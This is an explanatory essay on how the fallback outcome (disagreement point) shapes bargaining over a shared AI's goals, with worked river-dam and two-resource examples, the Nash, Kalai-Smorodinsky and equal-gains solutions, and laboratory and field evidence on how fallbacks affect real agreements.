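# The fallback outcome in bargaining over a shared AI's goals

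## What a fallback is and why a shared AI needs one

In bargaining theory, the fallback is the outcome that follows if the parties fail to agree. Economists usually call it the disagreement point and write it as *d*. It shapes a deal even when the parties agree, because each judges an offer against what it would have without a deal. The same holds in bargaining over the goals of a shared artificial intelligence (AI), a single system whose goals are set jointly by two or more principals. A principal is any person, group, firm or state whose wishes the system should serve.

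Suppose two states on the same river plan to have one AI run its dams. The upstream state wants to release water in winter to generate electricity, while the downstream state wants to hold it back until summer for irrigation. They could tell the AI to maximize power, the harvest, or a mixture of the two. If they cannot agree, the dams might stay under their present engineers, the upstream state might buy its own AI and run the dams for power alone, or an older treaty might oblige the states to split the water evenly. Each of these outcomes changes what one state can reasonably ask of the other, but none depends on which goal would be best for the river.

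Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that aligning an AI whose decisions affect several people is a problem of social choice, which means turning many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the outputs that human raters prefer. They think it largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people who prefer different things. Bargaining is one way to reconcile them, and it is the one that requires a fallback.

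### Utilities and feasible outcomes

A utility is a number for how much a principal values an outcome. The philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a set of three options whose numbers suit the river well:

| Goal given to the AI | Upstream state's utility | Downstream state's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.7 |
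| Harvest | 0 | 1 |

The 0.7 means that the upstream state is indifferent between getting the mixed goal for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of Power and a 30 percent chance of Harvest. The 0 and the 1 only mark the worst and best of the three options, and the choice of zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accordingly assume no privileged zero for any party's utility and no common unit between different parties' scales. The upstream state's 0 for Harvest therefore doesn't show whether Harvest would be better or worse for it than having no deal at all.

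The feasible set contains every pair of utilities the AI could bring about, including those it could reach by choosing between goals by lottery. An even lottery between Power and Harvest gives each state a utility of 0.5. Moving from that lottery to the mixed goal is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one principal better off and none worse off. Outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement form the Pareto frontier. In the river example, the frontier consists of two straight lines, one from Power to Mixed and one from Mixed to Harvest. The points along each line are lotteries between the goals at its ends.

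Two sensible states should end up on that frontier, because at any other outcome one of them could do better without the other doing worse. But the frontier doesn't determine which point they should choose, and any move along it makes one state better off and the other worse off. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence (2022)* gives the standard formal definition of a bargaining problem as a feasible set and a disagreement point, *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂), which is what each party gets if there is no agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that uses both to select one feasible outcome.

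### What the fallback does to a deal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider an outcome only if it leaves every party at least as well off as the fallback, *d*. Suppose the upstream state could get 0.85 by running the dams alone. The mixed goal, which gives it 0.7, is then ruled out, however fair it looks. The states can still agree on a lottery between Power and Mixed, but Power must have at least a 50% chance to bring the upstream state up to 0.85, and that leaves the downstream state with at most 0.35.

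The fallback is also the point from which the parties measure their gains. Utility has no natural zero, so each side's gain depends on the chosen starting point. If both states would get 0 without a deal, the mixed goal gives each of them a gain of 0.7. If the upstream state would have 0.6 anyway, the same goal adds 0.1 for it and 0.7 for its neighbour. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* notes that theorists often shift the scales so that *d* is zero for everyone. This shortens the algebra but makes it easy to forget that the zero represents a particular fallback.

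Finally, the fallback gives leverage to whoever loses least by refusing. The upstream state's fallback is still 0.6 and the downstream state's is 0. The upstream state could gain at most 0.4 from any deal, and it would lose a quarter of that by refusing the mixed goal. The downstream state could gain at most about 0.74, because any more would push the upstream state below its fallback. By refusing the mixed goal, the downstream state would lose 0.7, nearly all of its possible gain. (Measuring each loss against the party's own largest possible gain avoids comparing one state's units with the other's.) The upstream state can therefore hold out for more. Under the Nash solution, which picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains, the agreement moves from the mixed goal to a lottery that gives Power one chance in three, worth 0.8 upstream and 0.47 downstream. This shift comes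 entirely from the change in fallback, since the river, the AI and the two states' wishes are the same as before.

### Predicted and stipulated fallbacks

Sometimes the numbers in *d* are a forecast of what would happen without an agreement. This is a predicted fallback. Two governments negotiating over dams, for example, can ask what would happen if the talks collapsed. They may disagree about the answer, and either may bluff, but the answer is a matter of fact. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning (2017)* gives an example with AI, in which two parties who cannot agree on a policy for a joint AI may prefer to obtain separate AIs.

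According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)*, when an AI system has little effect on outsiders, stakeholders who fail to agree lose only the gains from cooperation. Disagreement is more dangerous when the system substantially harms others. The river is one of the more dangerous cases because whoever controls the upper dam controls the lower valley's water.

A predicted fallback also depends on what the parties would choose to do to each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes an arrangement in which each player submits a strategy to use if they reach no agreement. The result of playing the two strategies against each other is the disagreement point. The upstream state can then improve its position by planning to flood its neighbour's fields, provided that flooding would hurt the neighbour sufficiently more than it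 would hurt the upstream state.

In other cases, a designer has the AI work out what the affected people would agree to, without any actual negotiation, and then act on the answer. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment (2025)* includes a prompt that does this, called "virtual bargaining". It instructs a language model to list everyone involved in a situation and the possible ways of handling it, simulate a negotiation among rational actors who seek mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer. The prompt doesn't specify what the stakeholders would get if the simulated talks broke down. But a benefit is an improvement on something, so the model has to compare each proposal with some baseline. If the designer doesn't specify one, the baseline depends on what the model learned in training.

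A forecast cannot fill this gap, because a negotiation that never takes place cannot break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face this difficulty when they treat moral theories as bargainers competing for influence over one person who is unsure which theory is true. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, they see no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. Someone must therefore choose a disagreement point, and they judge the choice by whether bargaining theory then gives satisfactory verdicts. A stipulated fallback is one that a designer chooses in this way and tells the AI to assume.

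Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several natural choices of fallback. One, the "anti-utopia point", assigns each party the worst it could get from any available option. In the river example, this point is (0, 0), which no goal or lottery produces, because the worst option for one state is the best for the other. A stipulated fallback can therefore be an outcome that could never occur. They also list an outcome fixed from outside the problem, such as doing nothing.

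Their test is reasonable for philosophers comparing theories, but awkward for principals with money or territory at stake. A designer who chooses the fallback based on the verdicts it yields has already decided part of the division, and the losing side can fairly ask why the designer's sense of a satisfactory verdict should count.

*Intuitions of Compromise (2024)* treats the disagreement point as a sort of null action and argues that assigning utilities to it is not much different from assigning them to any other action. If that proves awkward, one can stipulate the utilities directly, or stipulate how far each available action would move each party from the fallback. This is a good reply to the worry that the numbers are hard to obtain, but it does not help much with choosing the null action. For the dams, "nothing happens" could mean that the present engineers stay, that the gates freeze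 in their current position, or that each state goes its own way. One could estimate the utilities of all three accurately and still not know which to use.

A designer could also set the fallback to a prediction of what would really happen if the principals failed to agree. This has practical appeal because no principal then does worse by joining than by staying out. But it is still a choice, and it lets the principals' existing strength shape the AI's goals. Moral philosophers who ground right action in agreement have often preferred a different starting point. With that tradition in mind, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that it may be enough for all stakeholders to benefit relative to an "originally fair bargaining position", subject to further conditions of symmetry. However, much of the principals' disagreement is about what would make a starting position fair.

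### Lloyd's bargained alignment target

The most direct case for building AI around a bargain is *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (2024), by the philosopher Harry Lloyd. Lloyd warns that an AI might optimize for the values of only one part of society. He argues that an alignment target, the thing that designers align the AI with, should therefore take account of moral disagreement among the people affected. He considers two existing proposals. One, inspired by voting theory, aligns the AI with the verdicts of a real or simulated "moral parliament", whose members represent the stakeholders' moral views. The other has the AI maximize socially expected choiceworthiness, roughly the average of how highly society's various moral views rate an option. Lloyd argues that both have several problems, and in particular that both fail to select attractive compromises. He proposes a target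 based on bargaining theory instead.

The river example shows how voting and averaging can both miss a compromise. Suppose one AI must serve a population in which 75 percent hold the upstream view and 25 percent the downstream view. In a majority vote, Power beats Mixed by three to one. Averaging the utilities, assuming the two groups' scales are comparable, also favors Power, which scores 0.75 to Mixed's 0.70. Both methods give the minority nothing, although Mixed would give each group 70 percent of what it wants. A version of the Nash solution that weights each group by its share of the population, with (0, 0) as the fallback, chooses a lottery in which Mixed has a five in six chance.

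Bargaining also avoids a problem with averaging, which requires someone to decide how one person's utility compares with another's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that this decision is itself a likely source of conflict, unless a small set of actors makes it for all of humanity. The Nash solution needs no such comparison, because rescaling one party's utility does not change the outcome it selects.

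Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is on the whole inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Their conclusion concerns a single person's moral uncertainty, though, and may not apply to principals who can walk away. States, unlike moral theories, can leave a negotiation and build their own AI, so the fallback has a practical purpose here that it lacks in the original setting.

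Bargaining relies less on comparisons of utility, but its dependence on the fallback partly offsets that advantage. The five-in-six result above came from measuring gains relative to (0, 0). Suppose the designer instead measures them relative to a random draw that gives each view a chance of sole control equal to its share of the population. This draw is worth 0.75 to the majority and 0.25 to the minority, and with it as the fallback, the same weighted rule selects Mixed slightly less than half the time.

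### The main candidates

Five fallbacks are the main candidates for a shared AI.

- The world as it stood before the AI takes each principal's position at some date before the system existed, with the dams under their old engineers.
- A world with no AI is a projection forward from now, in which nobody has such a system and the river's problems get better or worse without it.
- Each principal's best AI of its own, or solo AI, is the best system that each could build or obtain for itself, given what the others would then do with theirs.
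- Equal shares of resources would give each principal the same amount of water, money or computing power to use as it likes, an idea close to the one that Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop for a donor who divides her money among moral theories in proportion to her confidence in each.
- An equal chance of sole control, the random-dictator fallback, hands the whole AI to one principal drawn by lot.

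## How the choice of fallback moves the agreement

The principals also need a bargaining solution to turn any of these five fallbacks into an agreement, and the common solutions use *d* in different ways. If principals A and B have utilities uA and uB under a possible agreement, and dA and dB at the fallback, then their gains from agreement are uA − dA and uB − dB. In all three solutions below, neither principal does worse than at the fallback.

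### Three bargaining solutions

The Nash solution, as in the river example, maximizes the product of the gains,

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB).

Nash proposed this rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), with both fallbacks set to zero. The product is small if either principal's gain is small, so the solution avoids outcomes where one principal takes nearly all of the gain. A small move along the frontier increases the product if it adds a larger percentage to one principal's gain than it takes from the other's, and at the solution no such move remains. For example, if A gains 10 and B gains 40, a change that gives A 1 more and takes 3 from B increases the product from 400 to 407.

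Because the Nash solution multiplies each party's gain over the fallback, changing the fallback can change which proposal it selects. *Intuitions of Compromise* reports that people strongly prefer compromises with the largest product to those with the largest sum. In one of its scenarios, three groups of equal size consider plans to cut the cost of a medical visit. An even plan saves each group $51, while a lopsided plan saves one group $1 and the other two $101 each. The lopsided plan has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the even plan has by far the larger product. The experiment measures these savings from a fallback of zero. Suppose instead that, without an agreement, the two favored groups would save $50 each and the third would save nothing. The even plan's product of gains is then 51 × 1 × 1 = 51, and the lopsided plan's is 1 × 51 × 51 = 2,601, so the Nash solution selects the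 lopsided plan.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the fallback twice. Let mA be the most A could get from any outcome that B would still accept, and define mB in the same way. The solution is the point on the frontier where

(uA − dA) / (mA − dA) = (uB − dB) / (mB − dB).

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each principal gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Gains are measured from the fallback, which also sets each principal's maximum, because a principal with a better fallback accepts fewer outcomes and so lowers the other's maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived the rule from different axioms than Nash's. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that they wanted to prevent new options from leaving A worse off when B's maximum stays the same, which sometimes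 happens under the Nash solution.

The equal-gains solution, which economists usually call egalitarian, picks the largest gains for which

uA − dA = uB − dB.

The equal-gains solution is the simplest of the three, but it only makes sense if one point of A's utility is comparable to one point of B's. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff between 0 and 1. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the country doesn't join. Suppose that both sides get zero utility from failure, and that as the agreed tariff rises from 0 to 1, the EU's utility falls steadily from 1 to 0 while the country's rises from 0 to 1. All three solutions set the tariff at one half. Doubling every number on the EU's scale doesn't change what the EU wants, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still set the tariff at one half. But the equal-gains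 solution raises it to two thirds, which is worse for the EU.

### The straight-line case

The effect of the fallback is easiest to see when utilities add up to a constant, S, everywhere on the frontier. Splitting a sum of money between two people who value each extra dollar equally is the usual example. If A gets uA, then B gets S − uA, and the Nash solution maximizes

(uA − dA) × (S − uA − dB).

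The derivative with respect to uA is S + dA − dB − 2uA. Setting it to zero gives

uA = (S + dA − dB) / 2 and uB = (S − dA + dB) / 2.

Each principal receives its fallback plus half of the remainder, S − dA − dB. The other two solutions give the same answer. Each principal could gain at most S − dA − dB, so giving both the same fraction of their largest possible gain also gives them equal gains.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that when two players can pay each other and care only about the money, all the major solutions raise both payoffs from a given fallback by the same amount, as far as the total allows. In their example, two hot-dog vendors can sell at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers evenly if they choose the same place. Without a deal,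 both go to the beach, where they make $300 and $100. With a deal, the first takes the beach and the second the airport, for a total of $680. Equal gains give the first vendor (680 + 300 − 100) / 2 = $440 and the second $240, so the first must pay the second $160 of the $600 it earns at the beach.

The fallbacks affect the formula only through the difference between dA and dB. If both fallbacks improve by ten points, the agreement doesn't change. If only A's improves by ten, A gets five more and B five less. A's share of the total, S, is one half plus (dA − dB) / 2S. If A's fallback is ten points better than B's, A gets 55 percent when S is 100 but only 50.5 percent when S is 1,000. So if a shared AI would greatly increase the total, an advantage that one party already has would add much less to its share.

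In cases like this, the formulas are also hard to tell apart by their outcomes. *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) considers an observer who sees how people divided money but doesn't know their utility functions. If the fallback is fixed and the same for everyone, any record of divisions that fits the Nash solution also fits the equal-gains solution and the rule of maximizing total utility. Principals dividing something close to money therefore have more reason to argue about the fallback than about the formula.

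A straight frontier can also have a different slope, so that B gains more or less than one point for each point A gives up. The Nash solution is the midpoint between the place on the line where A gets exactly its fallback and the place where B gets exactly its own. For example, if the hot-dog vendors can't pay each other, they can only take turns at the beach. The acceptable stretch of the frontier then runs from ($300, $180) to ($540, $100), and its midpoint is ($420, $140). Sometimes the midpoint lies beyond the end of the real frontier, on an extension of the line. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the solution is then the end of the frontier, which is the nearest available place.

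### Raising one's own fallback

Under the straight-line formula, a principal with a better fallback gets more, and a similar result holds much more generally. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) shows that if one party's fallback improves while the feasible set and everyone else's fallback stay fixed, that party never ends up with less under any of the three solutions. Economists call this property disagreement-point monotonicity. It gives every principal a reason to argue for the fallback that is best for itself and to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

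With two principals on the frontier, anything A gains in this way comes at B's expense, but with three or more, another principal can gain as well. Bossert (1994) notes in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* that both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions allow this.

In the example of the two states on the river, suppose their AI can pursue only Power or Harvest, or choose between them by lottery. A third state buys the upstream state's electricity and shares its preferences exactly. If all three would get 0 without a deal, the Nash solution gives Power a two in three chance. If the upstream state's fallback rises to 0.5, the chance of Power rises to about 79 percent. This raises the utility of both the upstream state and the third state, although the third state's own fallback hasn't changed, and lowers the downstream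 state's utility.

The equal-gains solution prevents this, but it can require destroying some of a party's benefit. Bossert shows that when one party's fallback improves under that solution, all the others lose the same amount. In the river example, the chance of Power would rise from one half to three quarters, and the downstream state's utility would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The third state's utility would also have to fall to 0.25, even though the new lottery is worth 0.75 to it, so someone would have to destroy two thirds of its benefit. The theory permits this because it assumes that parties can always throw utility away, but few designers would want an AI to do it.

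### An example with two resources

Suppose A and B share an AI powerful enough to put vast resources to use, some nearby and some distant. Each principal's utility is 0 if humanity goes extinct and 100 if that principal gets everything. A cares mostly about what is close, while B cares more about what is far away:

| Resource | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| All nearby resources | 80 | 40 |
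| All distant resources | 20 | 60 |

In this example, a principal that gets half of a resource gets half of its value, and a principal that gets nothing is no better off than if humanity were extinct. The second assumption is harsh, but it keeps the numbers simple.

If A gets everything, the utilities are (100, 0). Giving B distant resources first raises B's utility at the least loss to A, because B gains three points for each point A gives up. Once B has all the distant resources and A has all the nearby ones, the utilities are (80, 60). B can then gain only by taking nearby resources, which give B half a point for each point A gives up, until B has everything at (0, 100). The frontier is therefore two straight lines that meet at (80, 60).

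The next table shows the agreement under each solution for five fallbacks, with A's utility first. The fallback numbers are illustrative, and later sections discuss how one might arrive at them. In the equal-gains column, a point on A's scale counts the same as a point on B's.

| Fallback | *d* | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | (0, 0) | (80, 60) | (66.7, 66.7) | (66.7, 66.7) |
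| The present, before the AI | (10, 2) | (80, 60) | (70.3, 64.8) | (72, 64) |
| History continuing without AI | (12, 8) | (80, 60) | (69.0, 65.5) | (69.3, 65.3) |
| Solo AIs | (70, 10) | (83.3, 50) | (85.8, 42.6) | (90, 30) |
| Equal shares | (50, 50) | (75, 62.5) | (70, 65) | (66.7, 66.7) |

The row for solo AIs illustrates the calculations. A will accept nothing below 70, which leaves B with at most 65. B will accept nothing below 10, which leaves A with at most 96.7. The largest possible gains are therefore 26.7 for A and 55 for B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 59 percent of their largest possible gain, which takes A to 85.8 and B to 42.6. To find the Nash solution, we extend the line for distant resources until it reaches both fallbacks, at (70, 90) and (96.7, 10). The midpoint, (83.3, 50), lies on the real frontier, so it is the Nash solution.

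When the fallback is solo AIs, the Nash agreement gives A all of the nearby resources and a sixth of the distant ones. The Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement gives A about 29 percent of the distant resources, and the equal-gains agreement gives A half. A does better with this fallback than with any of the other four, whichever solution the principals use.

Replacing extinction with equal shares as the fallback has a less predictable effect, because who gains depends on which bargaining solution the principals use. Under the Nash solution, B gains 2.5 points and A loses 5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A gains and B loses. Under equal gains, the agreement stays the same, because A and B receive equal payoffs under both fallbacks, (0, 0) and (50, 50).

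The Kalai-Smorodinsky result is unusual because it depends on the most each side could gain over equal shares. A could gain up to 33.3 points, because it can trade distant resources, which it hardly wants, for nearby ones. B could gain at most 25. Each side gets 60 percent of its largest possible gain, so A gains 20 points and B gains 15.

### Why three fallbacks give the same Nash agreement

The first three fallbacks all put the Nash solution at (80, 60) because the frontier bends sharply there. To move from that corner in A's favor, B must give up three points for each point A receives, so the move raises the product only if B's gain over the fallback is more than three times A's. To move in B's favor, A must give up two points for each point B receives, so the move raises the product only if A's gain is more than twice B's. If neither condition holds, the solution stays at the corner.

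With extinction as the fallback, A gains 80 at the corner and B gains 60, a ratio well within the limits. The gains are 70 and 58 if the fallback is the present before the AI, and 68 and 52 if it is history without AI, so neither fallback shifts the agreement. With solo AIs, A gains only 10 at the corner and B gains 50, which is lopsided enough that A can bargain for some of the distant resources. With equal shares, A gains 30 at the corner and B gains 10, so B can bargain for some of the nearby resources.

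Fallbacks can vary a great deal before they cross those limits. If B's fallback is 0, A's can rise to 60 without changing the agreement. If A's fallback is 0, B's can rise only to 20 before the agreement starts to shift in B's favor.

Nash's own example of barter also ends at a corner. Bill and Jack own some small goods and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's goods are then worth 24 to him instead of 12, and Jack's are worth 11 to him instead of 6. Suppose Bill's uncle had promised him a treat if the trade fell through. A treat worth 1 to Bill would raise his fallback to 13 and leave the trade unchanged. A treat worth 4 would change the trade only slightly, as the two would toss a coin for the ball.

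Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the agreement can also stay the same when they change the parties' weights instead of the fallback. In the three-option example from which the river's numbers were taken, the Nash solution picks the compromise worth 0.7 to each side for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

These fallbacks give exactly the same result only because the frontier has a corner. On a smooth frontier, even a slight change in *d* would usually shift the Nash solution a little. On a straight frontier with S = 100, A would get 50 with extinction as the fallback, 54 with the present before the AI, 52 with history continuing without AI, and 80 with solo AIs. The first three results are still close together.

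The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution never settles at the corner in this example, because it depends on the ceilings, which move with every change in the fallback. A gets 66.7 when the fallback is extinction and 70.3 when it is the present before the AI. When the fallback is history continuing without AI, A's figure drops to 69.0, even though its own fallback has risen from 10 to 12. This is consistent with Thomson's result, which holds the other party's fallback fixed, because here B's fallback has risen by more, from 2 to 8.

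The agreement also depends on how the principals define those ceilings. Kıbrıs mentions a variant in which each party's ceiling is its best outcome in the whole feasible set, including outcomes the other party would refuse. Both ceilings in the example would then be 100 whatever the fallback. With solo AIs as the fallback, the agreement would be (83.3, 50) instead of (85.8, 42.6), so B would get over seven points more.

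### Fallbacks that contain a powerful AI

On these scales, 100 is everything that a powerful AI could secure for one principal. Without such an AI, both principals get a small fraction of that, so neither can be far ahead of the other. A leads by 8 points in the present and by 4 if history continues without AI. A fallback that includes a powerful AI allows a much larger gap, and with solo AIs A leads by 60 points.

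When the fallback is solo AIs instead of extinction, B gets 10 points less under the Nash solution, 24 less under Kalai-Smorodinsky and almost 37 less under equal gains. B loses this much because A is much better than B at getting what it wants alone.

A rich fallback doesn't always move the agreement, however. A fallback of (40, 30), halfway from extinction to the corner, leaves both principals far better off than either of the worlds without AI would. The Nash solution is still (80, 60), because both principals' gains from agreeing have shrunk in the same proportion. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) treats this as a condition one might impose on a solution, namely that moving the fallback towards the agreement should leave the agreement unchanged. The Nash and equal-gains solutions meet this condition, but Kalai-Smorodinsky doesn't. Moving the fallback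 halfway from extinction to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, to (33.3, 33.3), changes that solution from (66.7, 66.7) to (69.0, 65.5).

Another reason the fallbacks without AI have a small effect is that the example assumes both principals would value a future with a powerful AI far more than anything they have today. Suppose instead that B is fairly content and rates the present at 50, while A still rates it at 10. The Nash agreement is then (55, 72.5), with B taking almost a third of the nearby resources. A principal with modest wants can therefore gain a good deal from a fallback that contains no AI, and has good reason to insist on one.

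## Evidence that fallbacks change real agreements

The bargaining formulas use one number for what each principal gets without a deal. In real talks, there may be no deal because the talks drag on, because something ends them, or because one party leaves for something else. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, worked out which of these cases the number should represent.

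### Stalemate, breakdown and outside options

The two states on the river could face all three fallbacks. While they argue, the current engineers keep running the dams, and each state receives its stalemate payoff. If the firm offering the AI loses patience and withdraws it, the talks end regardless of what the states want, and each receives its breakdown payoff. An outside option is an alternative that a state can choose to leave the talks for, such as an AI of its own.

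Binmore and colleagues study two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient. In the other, they want to settle because each refusal risks ending the talks. As the impatience or the risk becomes very small, both models lead to the Nash solution, but with different fallbacks. The fallback is the stalemate payoff in the first model and the breakdown payoff in the second. An outside option only sets a minimum that its owner must get.

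Suppose A and B are dividing a pie of 100 points. Each refusal brings a 10 percent risk of collapse, which would leave A with 30 and B with nothing. Let x be A's share when A makes the offer and y be A's share when B does. Each party offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless:

y = 0.1 × 30 + 0.9x

100 − x = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (100 − y)

The solution is x ≈ 66.8 and y ≈ 63.2. As the risk shrinks, both approach 65, the value the straight-line formula gives for fallbacks of 30 and 0.

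Now suppose that a collapse would leave both with nothing, but A can walk out at any time and collect 30 elsewhere. Without that option, the two would split the pie about evenly. B has no reason to believe a threat to leave, because A would be giving up 50 to get 30, so the deal stays at 50–50. If the option is worth 60, the threat is believable and B has to offer 60. B doesn't have to offer more, because A has no better option.

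| What A could get without B | Deal if this is a breakdown payoff | Deal if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 30 | 65–35 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 80–20 | 60–40 |

This distinction can reverse a result from the two-resource example, where solo AIs worth (70, 10) moved the Nash agreement to (83.3, 50). If the solo AIs are only outside options and the fallback is the present situation, the agreement returns to (80, 60), because that agreement gives both principals more than they would get by leaving.

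### Laboratory experiments

Economists have often treated outside options as the fallback in the Nash formula. This rule, called split-the-difference, would give A 65 points if A had an outside option worth 30. Under the rival rule, deal-me-out, an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than the deal on offer. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both rules, and deal-me-out performed well by comparison.

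*Honesty and Informal Agreements* extends both rules to informal agreements about how to play a game, where breaking the agreement carries no material penalty. Players then also face the burden of resisting temptation. That burden might change the terms of the deal or only determine whether a player is willing to join. Combining these two possibilities with the two rules gives four models to compare. Choosing between the two possibilities is much like choosing whether to treat something as a fallback or as a minimum.

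Fallbacks do affect agreements in the laboratory, though usually by less than theory predicts. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), people divide money, so under the straight-line formula a player's share should rise by half of any increase in their own fallback and fall by half of any increase in the other player's. The sizes of these two effects add up to one, and people's actual combined response can be expressed as a percentage of that total.

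In an earlier experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich, published in 2013, the fallbacks varied at random between 5 and 45 percent of the pie, and both players knew them. In one version, the players each made a single demand simultaneously, and both received only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the pie. Their shares responded to the fallbacks about 40 percent as much as the theory predicts. In the other version, players could exchange offers freely until time ran out, and the response was about 60 percent of the predicted one. With fallbacks of 45 and 5, the theory gives the stronger player 70 percent of the pie. A 60 percent response would give that player about 62 percent, and a 40 percent response about 58.

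A likely cause of the shortfall is that players are drawn to an even split, which they may think is fair or may simply expect each other to propose. Caution about losing the deal doesn't explain the shortfall, because Anbarci and Feltovich show that two standard forms of risk aversion would leave the combined response at its full size or make it larger.

The 2017 experiment tests this by making the even split costly for some players. At the University of Aberdeen, 176 people bargained in pairs over £10. They earned their fallbacks beforehand by converting the letters of words into numbers, at 15 pence a word, and one member of each pair had longer words to convert. In about a quarter of the 440 pairings, one player earned a fallback above £5 and so would have lost money by accepting an even split. The table shows the response as a percentage of the theoretical one.

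| | Single simultaneous demands | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half the pie | 27% | 67% |
| One fallback above half the pie | 70% | 82% |

With free bargaining, 42 percent of agreements were even splits when neither fallback exceeded half the pie, compared with 8 percent when one did. The 82 percent estimate has a confidence interval from 63 to 101 percent, so these players may have responded fully to their fallbacks or fallen well short of that.

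People sometimes accept less than their fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which, without a deal, one person would get roughly 80 percent of the money and the other would get little or nothing. A substantial number of pairs still split the money equally. They bargained face to face and signed a joint record of their agreement, so embarrassment may largely explain the equal splits.

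People may not press an advantage they got by luck. Hoffman and Spitzer returned to this question in 1985 and found that players exploited a strong position more when they had earned it and when the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable. The instructions mattered more than the earning, and even with both, the favored player got less on average than the fallback. A more recent experiment by Feltovich found a small but significant increase in the response to fallbacks when players had earned them.

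The size of the shortfall also depends on what researchers measure. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the players' patience, the risk of breakdown, the outside option and two other features of the talks across 32 conditions. People responded between 48 and 88 percent as much as theory predicted, depending on the player and on whether the measure was opening demands or final payoffs.

### A child allowance and a school budget

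In an experiment, the researcher can announce the fallback. Outside experiments, it can be hard to tell what the parties would do without an agreement, but a change in the law can provide evidence.

Married couples who can't agree about money might divorce, or stay together but cooperate less, each spending their own income. In the late 1970s, the British government transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. If families pool their income, this should not have affected what they bought. It should also have had little effect if spouses bargain with divorce as the fallback, as long as a divorced mother would have received the same allowance before and after the change. But if the fallback is an uncooperative marriage, the transfer improved wives' bargaining position, and spending should have moved towards what they wanted.

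Spending on women's and children's clothing did rise relative to spending on men's. Later analysis of a wide range of goods suggested that mothers and children had benefited at fathers' expense. Married couples without children showed no similar shift, so a general change in tastes or prices is an unlikely explanation.

This is strong evidence against complete pooling, and it casts doubt on the idea that divorce is the only fallback that matters. It is weaker evidence that couples bargain at all, because the same shift could occur if each spouse spent whatever money arrived in their own name. Spending might not shift even in an uncooperative marriage, because a husband could cut his own spending on the children by as much as his wife's income rose. The effect may also fade over time, because couples who marry after such a reform can allow for it from the start by having the wife pass some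 of the money back to her husband.

The fallback was much clearer in Oregon, where school districts asked voters to approve their budgets. If the voters refused, a district could spend only a reversion amount fixed by law. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) analyzes votes like these and assumes that officials want the largest budget they can get. The officials choose the proposal, and voters can only accept or reject it.

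The worse the fallback is for the deciding voter, the larger the budget officials can get approved. Suppose the voter would most like a budget of $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is zero, the voter will approve anything up to $20 million, since $10 million too much is no worse than $10 million too little. If the fallback is $6 million, the limit drops to $14 million, and if it is $9 million, the limit drops to $11 million.

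If voters refuse, officials can also make another proposal. When officials are unsure who will vote, their best plan is to start with a high request and lower it each time.

Before 1987, the reversion for school budgets in Oregon was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, with no adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) use this change to test the theory in *The twilight of the setter*. They find that the new rule sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion.

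### People's judgments about compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* examines what people would recommend to others, rather than what they will accept for themselves as in bargaining experiments, using scenarios like the one about medical bills. Each version of the survey had 102 participants, all U.S. adults. In the 216 responses where the two rules selected different plans, participants who saw only the numbers chose the plan with the largest product 116 times and the plan with the largest sum 37 times. With charts, participants chose the plan with the largest product in between 145 and 165 of the 216 responses.

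When both rules favored the same plan, participants who saw only numbers, without charts, chose it in 56 of 132 responses (42 percent), compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Many of them may have had trouble with the arithmetic, so the results with charts are probably a better guide to what people think.

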